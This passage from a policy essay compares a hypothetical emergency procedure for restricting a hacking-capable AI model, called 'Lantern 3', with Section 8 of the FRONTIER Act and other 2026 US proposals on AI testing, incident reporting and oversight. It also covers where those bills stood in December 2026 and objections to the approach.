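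On day 90 the government would have to bring a new test to the judge, and the hold would keep the weights private until she ruled, at most two weeks later. This procedure would not work against a foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts, or after a thief had posted the weights online. In either case, officials could only warn the people who defend networks.

### The closest bill in Congress

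The invented procedure closely resembles Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

| Step | Lantern 3 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Written, after an internal challenge | Written, with its factual basis, before a final order |
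| Notice | Gist with the standstill | Notice and a chance to fix the problem before the first order, unless there is no time |
| First order | 14 days | Up to 45 days |
| Reply | Within the 14 days | Developer has 10 days to request a hearing, Secretary has 30 more to rule |
| Final order | 90 days, renewed only after a new test | 90 days, renewed only on a new finding |
| Congress | Same day | Within three days, with a classified annex if needed |
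| Public | Told of both orders | Only final orders need publication, with redactions explained |
| Court | Can review either order | Can review a final order, or a constitutional claim at any time |

Several of the bill's details are better than usual American practice. The Secretary must state what would end the order and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so. If asked to lift the order, he must answer within 14 days. He can limit an order to particular users, uses or channels, so he could ban publishing the weights without restricting online access. An order also covers modified versions of the model.

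But the bill has no rule for classified evidence at the hearing or in court. The Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. Read literally, this means he must hand over the NSA's annex or decide without it. Officials would probably resist handing it over, and a court might then have to invent a compromise. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to give the developer an unclassified summary and letting a security-cleared advocate read the rest.

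The limit on court review is also worrying. If a first order runs its full 45 days and the Secretary never issues a final one, the developer seems to have no way to challenge the evidence in court. A start-up could lose a launch that way. However, the Secretary can't repeat the order without materially different facts.

Lantern 3 might fall outside the bill because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Breaking into one small company wouldn't qualify, though an attack on a hospital network might.

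It is also meant to stop officials from going around the procedure. Nobody in the government, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under section 8. That clause might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, since Commerce's letter relied on the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. An official who wanted to avoid section 8 could give a similar reason, and the developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

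### Other proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers the stage before a finding. Commerce would decide which models pose significant risks. Their developers would have seven days to report certain events and discoveries, including a capability that could seriously help attackers break into important software. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the heads of several committees, including the intelligence committees, which the FRONTIER Act leaves off its list.

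Under Moran's bill, governments couldn't use a report to regulate the developer that sent it, but they could use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. If Calder reported Lantern 3's hacking ability and Commerce then restricted the model, each could cite the bill to support its position. The protection encourages developers to be candid, so Congress should say whether a report can support an emergency order. The simplest answer would be to let a report prompt a government test and base the order on the results.

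Obernolte and Trahan's earlier House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. It would write CAISI into law and require it to evaluate American and foreign systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI would also certify private organisations to audit large developers. Such a law would provide testers for the Lantern 3 procedure and make it harder for a White House to close CAISI. None of the draft's section headings mentions a power to restrict a model. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act turned one part of the draft into a bill.

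Other bills would make federal testing compulsory. A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. An earlier U.S. Senate bill would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Compulsory testing would fill the largest gap in the June executive order, which doesn't let the NSA demand an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would take a middle course by requiring the very largest developers to hire licensed private assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

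The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants to improve the executive order without adding testing duties. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and developers don't fund them. Government agencies would still make the final decision. In the Lantern 3 case, one of these centres could run the internal challenge or the retest.

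Liu's centres would be independent of developers, but less clearly independent of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark is wrong. Publishing the centre's dissents, or at least the number of them, would help.

She also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on what an organisation does. In the Lantern 3 case, these criteria would determine which hospitals and security companies keep the command-line tool. A small hospital could then apply even if no one in Washington had heard of it.

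### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law. The House referred Moran's bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee. The broader June proposal was still a discussion draft in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bills that haven't passed die when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

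The November elections changed their prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also describes a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a business group's call for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But Trump can still veto a bill, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

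Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. She released an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main change would keep stricter state laws in force, whereas the July version would block new state duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. That dispute could stop the whole bill from passing, although it has little to do with section 8. Congress could pass the emergency procedure separately.

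### Objections to the whole idea

The main expense of a formal procedure is people, since few skilled evaluators have security clearances. An agency of CAISI's size could probably manage only a handful of contested cases a year, which is a reason to fund it better and restrict fewer models. Computing would cost much less. At the 30 million tokens per attempt given in the gist, the government's 100 attempts on Lantern 3 would use three billion tokens, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Although the full procedure takes time, the hosted model lost its riskiest tool on day 3, so the order was already protecting people during most of it.

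More people would also see the evidence, so leaks are more likely. The internal challenger, the advocate, the expert, the judge and some legislators would read the annex. But the developer's ordinary staff would read only the gist, which officials write assuming it may leak. The June order had almost no procedure, and journalists still obtained the letters. For an exceptionally dangerous secret, such as a new way to make a pathogen, officials could show the annex only in a secure room, to one advocate and one judge. They would give up some protection against mistakes in exchange for secrecy, and the file should record that choice.

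A third objection is that judges don't understand AI, and most don't. A judge can still check that officials tested the right version and applied their own threshold, but the procedure relies on the internal challenge and the retest to catch technical errors before the case reaches her. If both fail, she may well miss the error, even with an expert's help.

The most serious objection is that this procedure is licensing under another name. Officials may use a respectable procedure more often than they would a crude one, and developers may start asking for permission before every launch to avoid trouble later. For hosted models, the procedure still differs from licensing. A developer under a licensing system can't release anything until the government agrees, whereas Calder had already been selling Lantern 3 for two weeks, and officials had to justify every day of the restriction. As a further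 safeguard, De Mooy would make release the default when the period for a pre-release review runs out.

For open weights, the procedure would work much like a licence, because a developer that knows officials can stop publication at the last minute will sensibly ask them first. Supporters of the procedure should admit this and argue that it is worth it for the few models whose publication could do serious and lasting harm. The FRONTIER Act also has a licence-like feature, since large developers couldn't build or operate a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. The bill gives Commerce no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than to approval, though a later Congress could add such grounds with a short amendment.
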